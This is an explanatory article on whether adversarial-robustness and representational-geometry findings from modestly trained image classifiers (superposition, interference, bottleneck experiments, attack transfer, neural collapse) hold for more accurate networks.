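# Do robustness and geometry findings from modestly trained neural networks hold for stronger ones?

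## What are modestly trained networks, and why are findings drawn from them?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the function's outputs are mostly right. Researchers who study robustness measure how well those outputs hold up when the input is disturbed, and researchers who study representational geometry examine how a network arranges the information it has extracted. Both groups do much of their work on modestly trained networks, meaning networks whose accuracy is clearly below the best known for their task. The networks that companies deploy are usually stronger. Researchers can test whether a finding from a modest network still holds in a stronger one, and they have done so for a fair number of findings.

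### A classifier in miniature

The simplest example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. The usual dataset, MNIST, consists of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each made up of 784 brightness values (28 rows of 28). *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares 48 networks that classify these images. Each network has three layers, which turn the 784 values into 128, then 64, then 10. Each layer computes weighted sums of the values it receives, and every layer except the last replaces negative sums with zero. The final ten values are scores, one per digit, and the network picks the digit with the highest score.

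The network's intermediate values matter here as much as its answer. The 64 numbers it computes for an image just before the scores are that image's representation at that layer. We can picture the representation as an arrow in a space of 64 dimensions. The score for "7" measures how far the arrow reaches in the direction defined by the weights for "7". Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right.

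### Disturbed inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the network err. "Small" needs a definition, and the common one is a budget, ε (epsilon). If x is the original image and δ the change, the attacker may present x + δ for any δ that satisfies

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no pixel value moves by more than ε. (A common alternative, the ℓ2 norm, limits the overall length of the change instead.) Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), a public ranking of robust classifiers, use a budget of 8/255 for small colour images, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. Changes within a budget can wreck a good classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a digit classifier to 99.2% clean accuracy; a one-step attack brought it down to 6.4%.

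Most of the field relies on a multi-step attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Work out for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss, and move it a small step α that way.
3. Pull any pixel that has overshot the budget back to the edge, and repeat from step 2.

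In symbols, with y for the correct label and Π for the pulling back:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that other attacks using the same gradient information would seldom do much better.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified strength. This figure is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed where the one used failed. Croce and colleagues found that one published defence kept 18.5% robust accuracy against their standard battery of four attacks. When they ran one of the four with thirty random restarts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.4%.

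Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, PGD computes perturbed versions against the network in its current state. An ordinary training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Over a whole run this approximates a min–max problem,

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner part and the trainer the outer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues obtained a network with 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, whereas ordinary training could take a network of this type to 95.2%.

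In distribution shift, the test images differ from the training images because of something like fog or a worse camera, not an attacker. Croce and colleagues test an artificial version by averaging a network's accuracy over different kinds and degrees of image corruption, such as blur and noise, whereas an attack looks for the worst case. A network with higher ordinary accuracy tends to do better on shifted data, so researchers also use effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data beyond what the network's ordinary accuracy predicts.

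### Three directions in a plane

Representational geometry covers the distances, angles and dimensions of a set of representations, or of the directions that represent features and classes. A feature is a property of the input, such as a colour, a curve or the presence of a dog.

Most of what follows can be understood from a drawing of equal-length arrows that start at the same point on a sheet of paper, one for each class. Two arrows, for cat and dog, can be at right angles, so the reading along one is independent of the other. A third arrow, for truck, cannot be at right angles to both. The most even arrangement puts 120 degrees between neighbours, so each arrow points partly against the other two, with an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of −0.5. An image with cat evidence of strength 1 and nothing else gives a reading of 1 along the cat arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. Adding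 dog evidence of strength 0.8 lowers the cat reading to 0.6, although the cat evidence has not changed.

That drop is interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another because their directions overlap. Superposition is the arrangement that causes it: a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, along directions that cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, the reading of feature j is

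aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

and everything after the first term is interference.

Training can produce this crowded arrangement when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. Their overlap then seldom does harm, and the benefit of storing more features outweighs it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often the features occurred. When all were usually present, the network kept the two most important at a right angle and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number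 of dimensions. But crowding is still common in practical networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 classes from a representation of 512 numbers.

### Where 89% stands

"Modest" is relative to the task. On MNIST, the plain network of Mądry and colleagues, with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), makes fewer than one error in a hundred, so there is little room for improvement.

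Accuracies vary much more on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, from scratch on this dataset. The widest of their bottleneck classifiers, networks with a deliberately narrow layer before the class scores, reached 89.3%. Jordan (2024) tried to train convolutional networks as fast as possible in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*. Other work pretrains networks on a collection of images before adapting them to the task. *Pre-training of Lightweight Vision Transformers on Small Datasets with Minimally Scaled Images* (2024) used only CIFAR images for pretraining, while *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) used much larger outside collections. In *DINOv3* (2025), a network of 7 billion parameters stays fixed after pretraining, and only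 a simple linear classifier on top of it learns the ten classes.

| CIFAR-10 landmark | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best known in 2011 | 80.5% | Jordan |
| Vision transformer from scratch, narrow layer | 89.3% | Stevinson and colleagues |
| Small convolutional network, 3.3 seconds of training | 94.0% | Jordan |
| Human performance | about 94% | Jordan |
| Larger convolutional network, 46 seconds of training | 96.1% | Jordan |
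| Small vision transformer, CIFAR images only | 96.4% | *Pre-training of Lightweight Vision Transformers on Small Datasets with Minimally Scaled Images* |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a very large collection | up to 99.5% | *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 99.6% | *DINOv3* |

A network with 89.3% accuracy is therefore modest, though far from useless. Its error rate is about three times what a small vision transformer can reach without outside data, and about 27 times that of the network in the last row.

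ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is harder than CIFAR-10. In *MAPS* (2026), which examines 20 pretrained vision networks, AlexNet has an accuracy of 56.5%, ResNet-18 69.8% and the newer ConvNeXt-Base 84.1%. *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0% with training on ImageNet alone. The highest accuracies are around 90%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.1% for EVA-02 on 625 of the classes, and the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) lists 91.0% for CoCa, though the entry is not marked as verified. Annotators who rechecked the images for Kisel and colleagues found that 4.3% of them had no correct label among the 1,000 classes, so networks should not be expected to reach 100%. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record for linear classifiers on fixed features with 89.3%, which is a modest accuracy on CIFAR-10.

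### Four ways to fall short

A network may fall short of the best accuracy because it is too small, had little or no pretraining, or used a weak training recipe, or because its training stopped early.

A network's size, or capacity, matters most visibly under adversarial attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD attacks to train a tiny digit classifier with two filters in its first layer and four in its second. The trained network gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could make it accurate. However, parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy across designs. EfficientNet-B0 has 5.3 million parameters to AlexNet's 61.1 million, but its ImageNet accuracy is 21 points higher in the *MAPS* list.

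*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* shows the effect of pretraining data with the design held fixed. One large vision transformer scored 97.9% on CIFAR-10 after pretraining on ImageNet, 99.2% after a larger version of ImageNet and 99.4% after a larger collection still. Jordan notes that the 2011 record of 80.5% took 26 times more computation than his 94%, so the whole gain came from better methods. Longer training helped much less in his setting, where doubling a run from 20 passes through the data to 40 cut the error only from 6.26% to 5.99%.

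Accuracy alone cannot place networks on a single scale from weak to strong. A small network trained to its limit and a large one stopped halfway can both score 89% yet differ in most other ways. To get from 94% to 96%, Jordan quadrupled the number of passes through the training data, widened the layers, added new layers and shortcut connections, and blanked out parts of the training images. If the two networks differed in their geometry, the gap in accuracy would not identify which change was responsible. The changes are likely to have different effects, because width sets how many dimensions the features must share, data determines which features are worth storing, and a longer run keeps changing the representations after the network already fits its training examples.

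Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy to 87.3%. The network looks modest by that number alone, but more of the same training would not necessarily raise it.

### Why researchers use them anyway

The most obvious reason to use modestly trained networks is that they take little computation, so a study can train many of them. Two runs of the same recipe differ by chance because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, both controlled by a number called the seed. Jordan gives the typical standard deviation between runs on CIFAR-10 as 0.14 percentage points, so confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs. On one graphics processor, those runs take 11 hours with an ordinary five-minute training of ResNet-18 and about seven minutes with his fast method. For questions that need far more runs, he cites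 a study that trained 3 million networks to learn how individual training examples affect a network's outputs, and an earlier one of his own that trained 180,000, numbers nobody can reach with networks of 7 billion parameters.

Small networks also allow controlled experiments. A researcher can narrow one layer, keep everything else the same, and retrain with five different seeds. The same experiment on a large pretrained network would mean repeating the pretraining.

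Another advantage is known ground truth, which may be the hardest to reproduce at scale. Elhage and colleagues generated their own data, so they knew every feature and could check where the network represented each one. Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the largest total evidence. After an attack, they could recompute that total and verify that only the network's answer had changed, not the correct one. With photographs, researchers rely on human judgement to decide whether a perturbation has left the true class unchanged. For their image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues studied the final layer, where the class directions are rows of weights and the class names are given. In earlier layers, researchers have to search for the features first, and the search introduces errors.

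### From the networks studied to stronger ones

The inference in question is that a finding from the networks studied also holds in stronger ones. "Stronger" can mean a network with higher accuracy on the same task, or a larger and better trained one of the same kind, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. The inference has some support, because modest and strong networks share most of their components, much the same training algorithm, and often the same data. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that, although they had proved with toy networks that superposition occurs "in at least some regimes", they found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One network is enough to prove that superposition can occur, but predicting what happens in other networks takes more evidence.

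How much more a prediction about a stronger network requires depends on what it claims. Suppose that widening a layer in a small network raises robust accuracy by ten points, and that analysis traces the gain to reduced interference. The weakest prediction is that widening also helps in a stronger network. A bolder one is that it helps by about ten points. This can fail simply because a network with 95% robust accuracy can gain at most five points, and it is often unclear whether to compare points or the share of errors removed. Another prediction is that the gain in the stronger network still comes from reduced interference.

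The same mechanism can operate in a stronger network but have almost no effect. Stevinson and colleagues allow for this, arguing that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may dominate where capacity is tight and be secondary elsewhere. The direction of the effect can also hold without the mechanism, if the wider layer helps a stronger network for some unrelated reason. An engineer choosing between two layer widths would then still choose correctly, but one who relied on the small-network result to design a defence that reduces interference could find that it protects against very little.

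## What happened to one geometry finding when accuracy neared 100%?

In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Stevinson and colleagues trace some adversarial vulnerability to overlap between the directions a network uses for different classes. Most of their image classifiers were well short of the best known accuracy. When they repeated part of the analysis on a pretrained network that made almost no errors, one of their two main findings about image classifiers disappeared. They give no measurement of the other finding at that accuracy.

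The idea goes back to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and the increase closely followed the number of features per dimension. The first version of the ICML paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), adds a rule for which perturbation an attacker should choose. It follows that in image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions should predict the attack profile, which is the list of changes that an attack makes to the evidence for each class. Networks trained on the same data from different seeds should also end up with much the same arrangement of classes.

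### A narrow layer before the class scores

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck between a classifier's last representation and its class scores. An encoder compresses the representation to m numbers, and a decoder turns those into k scores, one per class. Both steps use only weighted sums. The ratio m/k is the number of dimensions available per class. With ten classes and m = 2, the ratio is 0.2, and the ten class directions have to share a plane. Raising m to 10 brings the ratio to 1.0, so every class can have a direction at right angles to all the others.

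The bottleneck guarantees crowding but makes the network unusual. The vision transformer in the 2025 version ends in a representation of 512 numbers, so without a bottleneck it would have about 51 dimensions for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Networks with many classes can be crowded without a bottleneck. ResNet-18 on ImageNet, for example, has about 0.5 dimensions per class.

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained the whole transformer, froze its weights, and then trained only the bottleneck. They did this with five seeds and four widths. For each seed, the narrow and wide heads received the same representation, so any difference between them must come from the head.

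### Which way the best attack pushes

Suppose that the network currently answers a and the attacker wants it to answer b. Let x be the input to the encoder, Wₑ the encoder's weights, and w_a and w_b the directions along which the decoder reads the two classes. The bottleneck values are h = Wₑx. Leaving other classes aside, the attack succeeds once w_b · h is larger than w_a · h. A perturbation δ changes the difference between these two scores by

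(w_b − w_a) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a)

where Wₑᵀ is the transpose of the encoder, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that points the same way as Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a) changes the difference most. So the best attack is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_b − w_a)

The transpose converts the desired movement inside the bottleneck back into changes to the input. Each input number changes in proportion to its overlap with the target class minus its overlap with the current class, so evidence for an unrelated third class also changes if its overlaps with those two classes differ.

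In the toy models, each input number is evidence for exactly one class, and the trained decoder turned out to be the transpose of the encoder. One arrow per class therefore describes the whole network. Evidence for a class moves the encoder's output along that class's arrow, and the class's score measures how far the output reaches along the same arrow.

Stevinson and colleagues show how much the arrangement matters by comparing two models with three classes each. An attack from one class to another leaves the third class's input unchanged in one model and changes it strongly in the other. We can reproduce the first case on paper with the cat, dog and truck arrows. Suppose they are 120 degrees apart and we attack a cat image so that the network answers dog. The truck arrow overlaps with the dog and cat arrows by −0.5 each. The difference is zero, so the best attack does not change the truck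 evidence.

If cat and dog are now at right angles and truck is directly opposite cat, truck's overlap is 0 with dog and −1 with cat, a difference of 0 − (−1) = 1. Dog's difference is the same, 1 − 0 = 1. The best attack adds as much truck evidence as dog evidence, because truck evidence lowers the cat reading. Suppose an image has cat evidence of 1 and nothing else, and the attack lowers the cat evidence by 0.35 and raises dog and truck by 0.35 each. The cat reading is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and the dog reading is 0.35. The network classifies the image as dog, although it still contains nearly twice as much evidence for cat as for dog.

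The even arrangement does not allow this. With 120 degrees between neighbours, the difference between the cat and dog readings is always 1.5 times the difference between the cat and dog evidence, however much truck evidence there is. The network can therefore rank dog above cat only when there is more dog evidence. Overlap helps an attacker only if it differs between pairs of classes.

PGD, the standard multi-step attack, does not use the formula, but its perturbations pointed in almost the same direction as the formula's. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random perturbations of the same length had a cosine of about zero. When the toy network had as many dimensions as classes and represented every class at a right angle to the rest, the researchers found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts at any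 strength they tried.

The close match is largely expected in a network made only of weighted sums, because the gradient that PGD follows is built from the same differences between class directions. The comparison therefore mostly confirms the algebra. Real image classifiers are a harder test because they have many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the head.

### Image classifiers from 59% to 97%

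For the ICML version, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with bottlenecks from scratch on CIFAR-10. They correlated the attack profile predicted from the class directions with the profile of the attacks that PGD found. They also measured how similar the arrangement of the classes was across seeds. In the toy models, they did this by listing the cosine between every pair of directions in each network and correlating the lists, so rotating a network's arrangement does not change the result.

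| Networks | Clean accuracy | Predicted against actual attack profile | Agreement of arrangement across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers from scratch, m/k = 0.2 | 58.7% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Transformers from scratch, m/k = 1.0 | 89.3% | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, narrowest bottleneck | 94.5% | 0.80 | no figure |
| ResNet-50, widest bottleneck | 97.2% | 0.33 | no figure |
| Pretrained transformer, fine-tuned | near 100% | no figure | order varies, no figure |

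As the bottleneck widened in the transformer, the classes had more room and the network also made far fewer errors, so either change could have caused the fall from 0.89 to 0.16. The transformer rows alone therefore don't rule out the possibility that interference explains attacks only on inaccurate classifiers.

The ResNet-50 results make that reading unlikely. ResNet-50 is a much deeper relative of ResNet-18, and its accuracy hardly depended on the bottleneck, with less than three points between the narrowest and the widest. The correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. And the narrow ResNet-50, at 94.5%, matched the theory far better than the wide transformer did at 89.3%. If higher accuracy were what broke the prediction, those two should be the other way round. The number of dimensions per class appears to matter much more. (The two designs differ in many other respects, so the comparison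 gives no exact price for accuracy.)

When the classes have plenty of room, the head contains little interference for an attack to exploit. In the 2025 experiments, wide networks were much safer than narrow ones against weak attacks but had much less of an advantage against stronger ones. At a budget of 0.01 per pixel value, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack rose from 61.7% with m = 2 to 81.8% with m = 10. At 0.05 it rose only from 4.9% to 10.5%, and at 0.1 almost no images survived at any width. The ICML version adds a control experiment on corruption, in which adversarial accuracy was between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. Attacks can evidently succeed without exploiting interference in the head.

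One of these may be interference in earlier layers. Another is brittleness unrelated to superposition. Stevinson and colleagues trained a small network to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, which it did with 100% accuracy. The network represented the numbers as sine and cosine waves, and these features were at right angles to one another, so they were not in superposition. Small perturbations still fooled the network by distorting the waves.

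The replication on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, differs on one point. Agreement across seeds did not fall as the bottleneck widened, nor did it fall on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Widening the bottleneck therefore does not always reduce agreement, even though agreement fell from 0.99 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10. Second Look Research, an independent group, has publicly released 80 vision transformers as *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*. They were trained on the same three datasets with five seeds per setting, so others can check these image experiments by measuring the geometry again without retraining. All 80 were trained from scratch, so they cannot be used to test what happens after pretraining.

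### A network with almost no errors

For the high-accuracy test, Stevinson and colleagues took a published vision transformer trained on 14 million images in 21,843 classes and then on the roughly one million images of ImageNet. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CIFAR-10 and added a bottleneck by the same procedure as before. Accuracy was close to 100%.

In the pretrained network, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied from seed to seed with no visible pattern. In the networks trained from scratch, by contrast, certain classes had clustered in every run, often in ways that make sense to a person, such as cat next to dog. The researchers identify the equal spacing with neural collapse, a state that networks can reach late in training.

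An order of the classes makes most sense in two dimensions, where the class arrows point outwards like the numbers on a clock face. Unlike the arrangement in the three-class example, equal spacing here is not harmless. Ten equally spaced arrows in a plane are 36 degrees apart, so each class has two close neighbours and one class directly opposite, and the overlaps range from 0.81 down to −1. All ten can overlap equally with one another only in nine or more dimensions. With a narrow bottleneck, the pretrained network therefore still has plenty of interference for an attack to exploit, and the only change is that chance now determines how that interference is distributed among the classes.

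The variation is more striking because the researchers name a single published set of pretrained weights as the starting point for the runs. Networks trained from scratch arrived at the same arrangement despite starting from unrelated random weights, but networks that started from the same pretrained transformer did not.

### Why mistakes could hold an arrangement in place

The researchers explain the difference through the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. Each cell contains the number of images of that class that received that answer, so correct answers are on the diagonal. A transformer trained from scratch confuses cats with dogs much more often than cats with trucks, whatever the seed, because the difficulty is in the photographs. Classes that the network often confuses end up close together in the bottleneck. Since the confusions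 are much the same in every run, the arrangement of the classes is too.

Training can lower the loss by moving the arrows closer together for classes that the network cannot tell apart. Suppose an image yields some evidence for cat and some for dog. If the two arrows are close, the evidence adds up to a high score for both classes, and the network has a fair chance of choosing the right one. If they point in opposite directions, the evidence cancels and a third class may win.

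This pressure nearly disappears when the network makes almost no errors. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. At 89.3% accuracy, the network makes 1,070 errors, spread over the 90 off-diagonal cells of the table. That is about 12 per cell on average, with many more in the cells for cat and dog. At 99%, it makes 100 errors, or about one per cell. With no errors, the table is the same for every pair of classes, so no order around the circle is better than another, and the random starting weights determine which one appears.

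The explanation is plausible and fits most of the other results. Agreement fell as accuracy rose on CIFAR-10, but it did not fall on the harder datasets, where a transformer trained from scratch presumably still makes many errors even with a wide bottleneck.

However, a network with a perfect score can still treat some wrong answers as more likely than others. It may label every cat correctly and still give dog a higher score than truck each time. The usual training loss works on these scores, pushing down each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network gives it. As long as those probabilities are uneven, the loss puts some pressure on the network towards a particular order, even if that pressure becomes very weak. The researchers' own toy models also show that a shared arrangement can persist at high accuracy. In one setting with strongly correlated inputs, networks with 100%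 clean accuracy remained so alike that about 98% of attacks transferred from one to another. The correlations in those models were part of the data and did not depend on the network making mistakes.

Stevinson and colleagues note that in image classifiers the arrangement depends on correlations between the representations that reach the head, rather than between the input classes. This suggests a variant of their account in which high accuracy accompanies the loss of clustering but does not cause it. Pretraining on thousands of classes, many of them animals, may give a network separate features for cats and dogs. Their representations would then no longer overlap much, and both the confusions and the clustering would disappear. A network that reached 99% accuracy by some other means might keep the clusters.

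We cannot use this test to decide between these possibilities, because the pretrained network was more accurate, had seen vastly more images, and was a different model that takes larger images as input. A pretrained network held at lower accuracy would help to separate the causes. The researchers describe the outcome in words, without a table, so we do not know how many seeds they compared, how low the agreement was, or how close to equal the spacing was. The ResNet-50 tables also leave out seed agreement. Those networks reached 94.5 to 97.2% accuracy, between the transformers trained from scratch and the pretrained one, so their seed agreement could have shown whether the shared arrangement weakens gradually or only in the last few percentage points.

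### Predicting the attack on a stronger network

So far, the attack-profile finding has held almost as well in a network with 94.5% accuracy as in one with 58.7%, provided that the bottleneck was narrow. Anyone applying it to a stronger network should first compare the number of classes or features with the number of dimensions they share. Overlaps in the head will probably predict little about attacks on a ten-class network with an ordinary wide head, whatever its accuracy, but they may predict a good deal in a network with a thousand classes and a few hundred dimensions.

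No measurements exist between 97% and 100% accuracy. The theory does not require the prediction to fail there, because the formula for the best attack uses the particular network's class directions and does not depend on how they came to be arranged. An analyst who can inspect the pretrained network could put its class directions into the formula and compute the profile, whatever the order of the classes. The prediction would change from seed to seed but could be just as accurate each time. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test on the existing networks.

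Stevinson and colleagues did examine attacks on another large pretrained network, a CLIP vision transformer, which learns from images paired with text and classifies about 70% of ImageNet correctly without training on it. They passed its activations through sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each set of 768 numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 49,152. In three of the four layers they list, the network still classified 99% of the unaltered images correctly after the rewriting, but no more than 2% of the attacked ones. The rewritten activations thus preserve most of what makes the attack work, so studying interference between features inside a large network looks feasible. The researchers call this work preliminary and do not compare the attacks with a predicted profile.

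### Attacks that carry over from one network to another

The shared arrangement is less well supported. It was very strong in transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 but absent in the one pretrained network tested. The reason for its absence is uncertain, but the present evidence does not justify assuming that the arrangement exists in networks that have nearly solved their task.

Its loss would matter mainly for transfer, in which an attacker who cannot inspect a network trains a substitute, computes adversarial perturbations for it, and tries them on the real target. This works surprisingly often. Stevinson and colleagues offer an explanation based on the formula for the best attack, which depends on the class arrows only through their overlaps. If one network's arrows are a rotated or mirrored copy of another's, every overlap is the same, and so is the best perturbation.

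They tested this in toy networks with seven classes in two dimensions, all with more than 95% clean accuracy. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different seeds produced dissimilar arrangements (agreement of 0.23), and 18% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, agreement was 0.47 and transfer 32%. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a cycle, agreement reached 0.88 and transfer 94%.

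The pattern was similar but much weaker in the CIFAR-10 transformers of the 2025 version. At a budget of 0.05, attacks transferred between seeds 38.8% of the time with m = 2 and 25.4% with m = 10. Part of that gap may be unrelated to geometry, because the networks with m = 2 had only 54% clean accuracy, and when a network's predictions are so often uncertain, almost any perturbation can easily change them. This concern applies less to the toy networks, whose accuracy was high throughout.

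Stevinson and colleagues report no transfer rate for the pretrained transformer, so the following argument about stronger networks is an inference. If the order of the classes differs at random between two networks, the part of an attack that works through other classes should help in one and may hurt in the other. This part is very large when ten classes are arranged on a clock face. For example, cat and dog might be neighbours in both networks, with frog next after dog in network A but on the other side of cat in network B. Frog's overlap with dog minus its overlap with cat is then 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.5 in A and 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5 in B, so the best attack from cat to dog adds frog evidence in A and removes it in B.

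The changes to cat and dog are only 0.19 in size and make up about 4% of the attack, measured by the sum of squared changes over all ten classes. The other 96% works through the remaining eight classes, and if those are in random order in network B, it will on average contribute nothing there. Under the theory, an attack computed on one nearly perfect classifier should therefore transfer poorly to another with a narrow head and a different class order. The modular addition network gives some support to this from a very different setting. It had 100% accuracy, networks trained from other seeds used waves of other frequencies, and none of the attacks transferred between networks with different frequencies.

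But transfer could stay high for other reasons even after the shared arrangement has disappeared. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the data from attacks on the representation, which insert vectors directly into a language model in place of text. It found that representation attacks can transfer if the two models' representations are geometrically aligned, and that data attacks transfer even when representation attacks do not. An adversarial photograph is a data attack, so it may transfer for reasons that the class directions do not capture.

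Defences can also create a shared weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a 2026 study of adversarially trained classifiers, compares which parts of an image different networks remain sensitive to. Ordinary networks shared almost none of these sensitivities, and attacks transferred poorly between them. Adversarially trained networks had consistently similar sensitivities, even across different designs, and plain PGD attacks transferred between them about as well as a method designed for transfer. If that result holds widely, two strong classifiers with unrelated class arrangements could still be fooled by the same attack because both had undergone adversarial training.

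Shared pretraining may have a similar effect. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same published weights have nearly the same early layers, even if their heads order the classes differently, so a perturbation that disrupts those layers should work on both. The loss of a shared arrangement is therefore no reason to expect safety from transferred attacks, and it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the network and can compute the perturbation directly.

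## What changes in a network late in training?

Stopping a training run early is one way to end up with a modestly trained network. The result may look like a slightly less accurate version of the finished network, but some properties appear only late in training, and others peak and then decline. A finding from a network stopped early can therefore fail in the same network a hundred epochs later. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

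Training keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss depends on how confident the network is. The usual loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. An image with p = 0.6 is classified correctly but still adds 0.51 to the loss, and raising p to 0.99 cuts that to 0.01. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) call the period after the training error reaches zero the terminal phase. In practice they count it from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabeled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

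### Neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers, covering three convolutional designs, seven datasets and a range of learning rates, for 300 or 350 epochs each. For each design and dataset they took the learning rate with the best final test error and followed the last representation before the class scores. The same four changes appeared throughout, and the researchers named them neural collapse:

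1. The representations of all training images in a class shrink towards one point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart in angle, with the angle as large as it can be.
3. The class directions in the final layer line up with these centred class means.
4. The network's answer becomes simply the class whose mean is nearest.

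The researchers also proved that if the first two properties hold exactly, a final layer trained with the usual loss will have the other two.

The angle in the second property follows from a short calculation. Let u₁, …, u_k be the centred class means of k classes, scaled to length 1, with the same cosine c between every pair. Centring makes them add up to zero, so

0 = ‖u₁ + … + u_k‖² = k + k(k − 1)c

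and therefore

c = −1/(k − 1)

The squared length of a sum cannot be negative, so no arrangement can have a lower average cosine. For three classes, c is −0.5, which corresponds to the 120-degree angles between the cat, dog and truck arrows. For ten classes, c is −1/9, or about −0.11, which corresponds to 96.4 degrees. This shape is called a simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.

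*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that the characteristics of collapse begin to appear before the terminal phase and then strengthen gradually. A network stopped at 99% training accuracy may already have a rough simplex, with images spread widely around each corner.

These changes barely show in test accuracy. Between the start of the terminal phase and the last epoch, Papyan and colleagues' DenseNet went from 91.14% to 91.19% on CIFAR-10. The median gain over all 21 combinations of network design and dataset was about 0.35 percentage points, and three combinations lost accuracy, two of them on ImageNet. A network can also be late in training and show collapse while still being modest. Papyan and colleagues' ResNet-18 ended at 89.4% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the widest transformer that Stevinson and colleagues trained from scratch. The ResNet-18 was trained without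 data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which would probably have raised its accuracy.

### Too many classes for the layer

A simplex with k corners needs k − 1 dimensions, so the narrowest bottleneck in the previous section is too small to hold one for ten classes. The pretrained transformer's equally spaced classes could at best form a ring in that bottleneck. The last representation of ResNet-18 is also too small to hold a simplex for the classes of ImageNet.

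*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists three more conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse: classes have equally many examples, near-identical inputs don't carry different labels, and training continues past zero error. Language models violate all four. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, so every token in its vocabulary is a class. Some tokens are far more common than others, the same opening words can have several correct continuations, and most models see their training text at most a few times.

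Wu and Papyan trained language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. The models had 29,233 classes, far more than the 1,024 numbers in the widest representation. Larger and longer-trained models moved part of the way towards collapse. The spread within each class fell sharply, and the models' predictions matched the nearest-mean rule more often. The average overlap between class means fell to about 0.001, but the overlaps became less equal, which suggests that the remaining interference was concentrated in certain pairs of tokens. The class means did spread more evenly over the sphere by a looser measure that does not require a simplex.

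The third property, the alignment between class means and class directions, did not develop with scale. It did track validation loss, explaining about 32% of the variation, when Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Evidently, a relationship can hold among networks of one size without holding across sizes. Wu and Papyan caution that they tested only a single small architecture trained for one epoch, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

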